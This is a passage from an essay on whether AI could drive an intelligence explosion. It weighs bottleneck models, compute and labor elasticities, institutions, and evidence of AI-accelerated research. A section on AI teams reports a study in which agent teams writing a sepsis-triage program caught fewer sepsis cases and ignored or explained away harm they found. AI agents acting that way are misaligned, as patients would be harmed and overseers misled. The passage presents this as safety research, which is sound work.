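He treats these as opposite ends of a spectrum and considers the toolbox model more plausible. He expects that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. Speeding up AI would then mean speeding up the whole economy.

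To show how much progress depends on tools, he imagines the world of 1950 losing its combustion engines or telecommunications, which would turn economic growth negative until people rebuilt them. The example shows that these tools were necessary, but a necessary input isn't always a bottleneck. A chip factory would also stop without oxygen for its staff, yet extra oxygen wouldn't help it make more chips. To choose between the models, we need to know how much progress would speed up if thinking improved and everything else stayed the same.

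### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. Techne has improved much more than intelligence over historical time, and it varies more from person to person. They infer that if machines overtook human techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive, so human organizations could keep AI under control.

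A wider range takes longer to cross at a given speed. Suppose the most capable person has twice the intelligence of the least capable, but a thousand times the techne. A machine that doubles both abilities every year would need one year to cross the human range in intelligence and about ten years in techne. But the differences between people don't determine how fast the machine improves, and an AI system can also gain techne quickly by using existing tools. Once it can operate a computer well, it can use much of the software an engineer uses, though it may still need someone to run factory machines.

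### A company that designs chips with its own chips

The technologist Ramez Naam argued in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of people working together with software and large online stores of knowledge. One of his examples was the chip maker Intel, whose staff designed new processors on computers that used its earlier ones. Faster processors allowed more detailed simulations and let design software take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each project.

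Intel's products therefore improved the company's ability to design new ones, but this didn't produce runaway growth. Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's growth in revenue, staff and servers. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful, but that negative feedback tends to slow it down.

The Intel example is enough to refute the claim that self-improvement always leads to runaway growth, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. A company's revenue can slow because it runs out of new customers, even while its designs improve as fast as ever. Computers also did only part of Intel's design work. If simulations and other automatic steps took 40% of the time needed to design a chip, infinitely fast processors would cut that time by only 40%. AI systems that could also do the remaining work would remove this limit. Until AI systems can do that, the result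 depends on how far the fast parts can make up for the slow ones.

### How easily one input replaces another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, and firms respond by using 0.5% less of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. A workshop with ten frames can build at most ten bicycles, however many wheels it has. When the elasticity is very high, the inputs are almost interchangeable, like two brands of gasoline.

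A common formula for two equally important inputs, *X* and *L*, with an elasticity of *σ* (sigma) is

output = [½*X*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

In the table, *L* stays at 1 while *X* grows. For example, *X* could be the labor of AI systems and *L* the labor of people.

| Elasticity | *X* = 1 | *X* = 10 | *X* = 100 | *X* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
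| 0.3 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.3 | No limit |

Increasing one input can raise output without limit only if the elasticity is at least 1. Below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling, and output gets close to it quite early. The formula is undefined at exactly 1, but its values approach the square root of *X* times *L* as the elasticity approaches 1.

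### Weak links in the economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to a whole economy. They model production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so one task can't easily replace another. Growth then depends less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

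Their model builds on an observation that the economist William Baumol published in 1967. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their share of the economy tended to shrink, while services that were hard to speed up took a growing share. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. People do a share of the tasks that shrinks toward zero, but they still earn about two-thirds of all income because the economy can't do without those tasks. Growth settles at a steady rate even though automation continues.

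Research has weak links too. Charles Jones, one of the three economists, points out in a later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that computers can invert a matrix, a laborious calculation, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Because of such weak links, The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* distinguishes sharply between automating most tasks and automating all of them.

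*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 to estimate how much weak links matter. Most studies find that the elasticity between capital and labor is below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also replace labor with capital by automating more tasks. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

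Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Even infinite productivity in half of all human work, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.75, infinite productivity in that half would make output 3.4 times as large.

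The software figure covers only the tasks that software does today. If better software took over work that people do now, *s* would increase. Jones and Tonetti find that most of the benefits of automation have come from automating new tasks. They estimate that US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated.

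That estimate depends on asking ChatGPT's research tool how far businesses had automated each task in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this lower bound falls to 0.1 points, so the historical case for their model is less secure than the 87% suggests.

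Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to further automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of US business as a whole, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, provided machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do a small share of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

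Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists' belief in weak links. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about how soon machines will remove them. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. A low elasticity makes the remaining human tasks more important, but we can't infer from it how long people will keep doing them.

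### Capability and efficiency in AI research

For an intelligence explosion to occur, AI systems would only have to take over the tasks involved in AI research, not work such as nursing patients or rewiring old buildings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a model of weak links to those research tasks.

He objects that the usual model of research treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI progress into two parts:

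- Capability, *α* (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Efficiency times the available computing power gives the amount of AI labor, *X*, measured in equivalent human researchers.

If there are *L* human researchers, and the elasticity between tasks is *σ*, then

research capacity = [*α*^(1/*σ*) × *X*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*σ*) × *L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

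As AI labor becomes unlimited, research capacity approaches a ceiling of

*L*/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.83. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.61 | *σ* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 35 | 3,480 |
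| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 | 763,000 |

With his elasticity, research can therefore reach at most about 6 times the human-only level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Part of this gain comes from researchers moving to the tasks AI can't do. When AI takes over half the tasks, this doubles the human effort on each remaining task. The rest comes from doing the automated tasks so much better that they partly make up for the slower human ones.

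Adding more AI labor soon stops helping much if AI can't take on new tasks. If AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labor as human labor raises research to 4.3 times the human-only level, and a hundred times as much raises it to only 5.5 times. A shortage of AI labor can limit research just as much. If AI can do 90% of the tasks but computers supply only as much labor as the human researchers, total research only doubles.

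### The two conditions for an explosion

The next step is to let research improve both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli uses Jones's 1995 research equation, with research capacity in place of the number of researchers. *A* now stands for the level of AI technology, while *λ* still allows for duplicated effort and *β* for ideas that get harder to find. As *A* rises, efficiency grows in proportion to *A*^*η* (eta), and the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to 1/*A*^*μ* (mu). With a fixed human workforce and fixed computing power, an explosion requires both

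*λη* > *β* and *λμ* > (1 − *σ*)*β*.

The efficiency condition requires AI labor to more than double each time the total research done so far doubles. The capability condition requires the same of the ceiling set by the human tasks. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the human tasks limit progress even as the supply of AI labor grows. If only capability improves fast enough, there is too little AI labor for the growing number of tasks it has to cover. When both conditions hold, *A* goes to infinity at a definite date. AI never does every task in this model, so an explosion doesn't require full automation if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

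Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives two ratios, each of which must exceed 1. Tadepalli calls them the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and estimates them from recent growth rates. The efficiency returns correspond to Eth and Davidson's ratio *r*, applied to the cost of running AI systems. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. In continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

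He starts with METR's time horizons for capability, which have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. He attributes 46% of the continuous growth rate to better software and the rest to more computing power. He uses the time people took to finish METR's tasks to work out how many new tasks a longer horizon covers. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people.

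Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | — | — | 49% |

Although 49% of the simulations end in an explosion, that figure isn't the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and he considers the data too noisy for a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of this rate vary widely across the studies he uses. One implies that improvements whose benefits don't depend on model size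 raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Nobody has directly estimated the elasticity between AI research tasks. The figure of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. The elasticity strongly affects the ceilings in the earlier table, but has less effect on whether an explosion occurs. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still enough for an explosion.

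The estimate of how quickly AI takes over tasks is also shaky. It is based on 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. The best public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours, so the calculation extends the pattern to tasks longer than any in the sample. When Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon covers only about 30% of the remaining work. With an elasticity of 0.3, that figure would reduce the capability returns to about 0.8, too low for an explosion.

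He also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But in METR's results, models repeatedly fail some tasks while reliably completing others of the same length. For example, a model that is bad at reading graphs may need human help with a step that takes a person only two minutes.

The model also treats AI systems with better research judgment than any human only as an efficiency gain, which may make an explosion look less likely than it is. It leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which may have the opposite effect.

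### Can research labor replace computing power?

AI companies test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Better researchers might use less by choosing their experiments carefully or trying ideas on small models first. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity between research labor and the computing power used for research. To show why this elasticity matters, they first work out the conditions for explosive growth, assuming that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and that the supply of computing power is fixed. The table gives these conditions, with an example in which *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4.

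| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* > *β* | Explosion |
| Exactly 1 | *λ* × labor's weight in research > *β* | Explosion only if labor's weight is above two-thirds |
| Below 1 | *β* < 0 | No explosion |

A negative *β* would mean ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So they don't expect better software alone to produce an explosion if the elasticity is below 1.

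One study collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering parts of the period from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time. The more the companies increased computing power per employee in response, the higher the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two appeared to replace each other easily.

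Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing power as the leading models get larger. They replaced total computing power with the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of those models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case of fixed proportions.

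An invented example shows how the same behavior can support both conclusions. Suppose researchers' pay doubles, the price of computing falls by 90%, and the largest models need 100 times as much computing power as before. A company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much computing power.

| What the company buys | Price relative to pay | Amount per researcher | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
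| Computing power | One-twentieth of its old level | 100 times as much | 1.5 |
| Full-size experiments | 5 times its old level | Unchanged | 0 |

The company took advantage of a lower price per unit of computing power. The price per experiment was much higher than before, but the company still bought as many experiments per researcher.

The data can't reliably show which measure is right. They include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near 0 badly wrong.

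The higher estimate has problems too. Allowing for the size of the leading models changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if total computing power were the right measure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line.

Even if experiments are a bottleneck, AI systems might find ways to run more of them with the same computing power. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A one-time gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the small experiments still have to grow along with the leading models. But AI systems that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could keep reducing the computing power each one needs.

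### Delay or prevention

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labor, data, and the computing power needed to train models and to run AI researchers as possible bottlenecks, along with computing power for experiments. In its model, the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.8%, that loop has a strength of 0.4. A bottleneck lowers one of these elasticities and so weakens the whole loop. The strengths of all the loops must add up to more than 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers.

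They also make a rough estimate for the process as a whole, in which progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

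Their model also allows AI to increase economic output, which pays for more computers and data. A shortage of computing power could therefore stop an explosion based on software alone but only delay a slower one that includes chip factories and power stations. The length of the delay would depend on how fast companies could build. A bottleneck would prevent an explosion altogether only if some essential input stayed scarce however much money and AI labor went into expanding or replacing it. Human research judgment might be such an input, or AI systems might acquire it within a few years. Existing estimates of the elasticities and rates of automation are too uncertain to determine which bottlenecks would last.

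## Institutions and groups as a factor in growth

A company with enough researchers and computers still has to organize them. People do this through institutions, which *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) defines as "the established ways we organize knowledge, work, and governance". Courts, markets, scientific journals and companies are all institutions in this sense.

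### What organization adds

Suppose a product takes ten crafts to make, and each craft takes a year to learn. Ten people who each learn every craft need 100 years of training in total, while ten specialists need ten years. The specialists are no more intelligent, and together they know the same ten crafts. But each specialist depends on the other nine, and in a large economy most of the people a specialist depends on are strangers. A builder can order steel from a mill she has never visited because a court will make the owners deliver it or return her money.

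Organized groups also check each other's work. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, two such reviewers miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same errors. The value of checking therefore depends on how much the reviewers differ as well as how good each one is.

Institutions can also finish work that takes longer than a career. A medical study can follow patients for fifty years because each retiring researcher hands the records and the job to a successor. The concept of the collective brain explains how people come to share ideas, while institutions affect who gets paid to develop an idea and who has to look for its faults.

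### New social units

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single vast mind improving itself. They see human intelligence as already collective, and argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from social organization and created a new social unit rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, but the accounting system as a whole could do things he couldn't.

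In one forecast, the next leap in intelligence would come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Intelligence would then grow "like a city".

The later steps in this history fit the argument well, since technology advanced enormously after brains stopped growing. But hominid brains roughly tripled in size before that, which fits the argument badly. Evans and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. But Dunbar measured intelligence by the relative size of part of the brain, so his finding suggests that social life favored better brains rather than making them unnecessary.

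Evans and colleagues also compare these leaps to the major evolutionary transitions, eight changes that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith listed in 1995. In one, single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi. In another, solitary insects gave rise to colonies with sterile workers. The last is the change from primate societies to human societies with language. In many of these transitions, units that could once reproduce independently could afterwards do so only as part of a larger whole. Several also brought a new way of storing or passing on information.

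| Feature | Cells in an animal | People in a company | Copies of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members specialize? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have different instructions |
| Do they reproduce only through the group? | Yes | No | No, anyone with the model and a computer can copy it |
| Why do they cooperate? | Nearly identical genes | Pay, law and trust | Training and instructions |

Companies resemble organisms in that their members specialize, but the resemblance in reproduction is loose. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, so natural selection can't favor liver cells that leave it. An employee can resign, and a company's success doesn't determine how many children its staff have. The biological theory explains how selection came to act on the larger unit, but it doesn't carry over to companies or AI systems. Copies of an AI model are nearly identical, like cells in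 a body, but they can work for users with opposing goals.

Most of the evolutionary transitions did not produce intelligence, and the one that led to animals also led to mushrooms. The analogy therefore gives no date or growth rate for AI. It suggests that a group of specialized agents should achieve more than one agent with the same computing power, which researchers can test. Even if that is true, it counts more against forecasts of one dominant mind than against an intelligence explosion, because a society of agents could also improve explosively.

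### A conversation inside one model

For evidence from AI, Evans and colleagues rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that two of them co-wrote. Kim, Lai and colleagues collected the reasoning that two models wrote out before answering 8,262 problems. They used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in it, such as questions and answers, changes of viewpoint or disagreement. One of the two models, DeepSeek-R1, produced questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often than a similar model without reasoning training, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the text. They call this conversational pattern a "society of thought".

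To test whether the pattern helps, the researchers used a smaller model and a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening a signal inside the model that is active on conversational words such as "Oh!" raised the success rate on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the signal in the opposite direction reduced the success rate to 23.8%.

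They also trained small models on the game, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. In one model, self-questioning and disagreement became more common without any reward for them. Models that had first studied dialogues learned faster than those that had studied monologues. After 40 training steps, one model solved about 38% of puzzles if it had studied dialogues and 28% if it had studied monologues. After 150 steps, another solved 40% and 18%.

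Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. Kim and colleagues suggest only that it might play a causal role. Their causal experiments used small models, mostly on one arithmetic game. Strengthening the signal also led the model to check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, which a solitary thinker can also do.

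Even if the social interpretation is right, all the voices belonged to one model working through one text, so the process didn't require trust between strangers or division of work among people in different places. The study is at least as encouraging for someone who expects a single powerful mind, since it suggests that one system can get some of the benefits of a group by itself.

### From invention to adoption

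In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions limit how fast AI changes society. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and from adoption of those products. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and convincing law firms to use the tool is adoption.

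Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. One of their comparisons is the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work, which took about forty years.

Early chatbot use shows a similar gap. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan published by the World Bank, cites estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply that AI made the hours in which people used it about 25% more productive, but the total gain was small because they used it for so few hours.

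*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes intelligence from power. According to a summary, it attributes human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. Organization is another source of power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence is defined broadly as the ability to achieve goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin could have a canal dug because a huge state carried out his orders, and an equally clever person without his position could not. This is a good reason not to infer an AI system's power from its intelligence alone. But Stalin wasn't born with his position, and intelligence can help someone gain power as well as use it.

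In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many of the limits on a self-improving AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and planned to test how close AI was to automating its own research, but they still expected human and organizational change to set the pace for society. They don't treat that pace as fixed. For example, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, they want to know how regulators could make the trials faster.

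*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could differ from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. The objection is fair because, while an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, an AI system can help write the new software and train the staff who will use it.

Slow adoption elsewhere is also a fairly weak limit on AI research. AI companies can use their own tools without waiting for law firms or hospitals to reorganize. They still need customers to pay for computers and to show developers where the systems fail. Narayanan thinks developers increasingly need this feedback because they have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet. The gap between invention and adoption is therefore better evidence about how soon the economy will change than about whether AI research will speed up.

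### Teams of AI agents

Groups of AI agents need organization too. Two studies from late 2026 compared such groups with a single agent, one on safety and the other on how well agents served people who had to share something. Neither study measured the speed of research.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave tasks to one agent or to a team with a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445. The safety score was the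 percentage of sepsis cases the program caught.

A more capable model didn't reliably make a safer team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In another task, agents recommended news articles, and the safety score was the percentage that weren't misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

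Teams with lower safety scores usually had higher business scores, for example because the hospital spent less. These teams had balanced the two goals differently, and the scores don't show that they were less able.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers kept to their own parts, tested the whole program less often, and more often ignored or explained away harm they found. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to 4 when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task. Making agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

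*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. In 77 scenarios, several users wanted something they had to share, such as a computing budget. Either one coordinator acted for all of them, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

| What the users shared | What the score measured | One coordinator | One agent per user |
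|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added before a deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, which involved group bookings and food orders, coordinators honored a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. This was partly because coordinators received everyone's requests directly, while teams had to pass information around.

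Larger groups did not always have more active agents. When groups shared a computing budget, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took any action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. The average number of active agents therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6, although the larger groups also faced different scenarios.

Simple rules made a large difference. Three extra instructions raised the clinic teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator hadn't received those instructions. In the group orders, when Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until an agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without this rule. Rules like these are basic institutions, so the results support Evans and colleagues' view that developers should work on how agents are organized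 as well as on the agents themselves.

### Organizations made of copies

A company that doubles its human staff has to find and train the new people, but an AI company with enough computers could copy an agent along with everything it has learned about a project. It could also change the rules for every copy by editing one document. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI workers that never sleep.

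Large teams of AI agents can already do difficult work. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also cite a study in which simulated firms staffed by AI agents were more effective than individual agents, but less aligned with human values.

In the model of AI research, better organization could raise *λ* because researchers would duplicate less of each other's work. If *λ* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 40 times as fast, instead of 10 times. If *β* is 0.6 and computing power is fixed, this change would turn slower-than-exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. But to raise *λ*, a reform has to increase productivity by more as the workforce grows. A reform that made every team twice as productive would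 double the speed of progress without changing the shape of the growth curve.

Copies also tend to make the same choices as each other, a weakness that human staff share to a lesser degree. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose option B. In one test, each agent in a group received a different random number, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. The numbers barely changed how many agents chose A overall, but they produced a better mix of choices within some groups. Copies that share blind spots are also poor at checking each other's work because they miss the same errors. A company could use a different model as the reviewer if it has one that is good enough.

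*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. AI agents would still need ways to divide work and settle disputes, and they could probably design some themselves. Other institutions depend on people. For example, agents can agree on how to test a drug, but they can't make a regulator accept the results. Better organization among agents will therefore probably speed up software research, which they can do mostly among themselves, before it speeds up work that needs people's consent.

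## Evidence that separates the two kinds of model

Evidence helps us choose between two models only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Single-dimension and multidimensional models imply different answers to four questions.

| Question | Single-dimension model | Multidimensional model |
|---|---|---|
| Do abilities rise together? | Yes, so one score predicts the rest | Partly, and some can rise while others stall |
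| Does AI research speed up as AI does more of it? | Yes, and the speed-up keeps growing | Yes, until a bottleneck limits it |
| Do fields that need only thought outrun those that need experiments? | Only briefly, because better thinking soon shortens the experiments | Yes, for as long as the experiments stay slow |
| Does the wider economy follow? | Yes, soon after machines overtake people | Slowly, or only where other inputs grow too |

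The first prediction is about ability dimensions and the other three are mainly about growth factors, so the evidence could support one group of critics but not the other.

### Do abilities rise together?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives the company's figures for longer tasks. The last column below shows how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew.

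| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9× |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6× |

We would expect roughly this result if one underlying capability had risen. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test with the same slope. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed. Staff may have learned which tasks to give the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

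Success varied much more between kinds of work than over seven months of progress. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a trained model for its users. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents this as a contrast between watching tests and writing core code.

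The contrast alone doesn't show that the abilities are separate, because some tasks can be harder than others on a single scale. People, too, may find it easier to watch a training run than to write this kind of code. The order of difficulty has to differ between test-takers to count against a single scale. *Humanity's First Exam* found such a difference, since the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. One number therefore summarizes the recent progress of AI models fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how their abilities compare with ours.

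### Does AI research speed up as AI does more of it?

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, and some of the ratings used in the estimate come from Claude.

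A small outside team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

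*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72.

A survey at OpenAI suggests an effect of similar size. The median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If output rises only with the square root of headcount, the figure is about 1.3. However, respondents were answering a hypothetical question.

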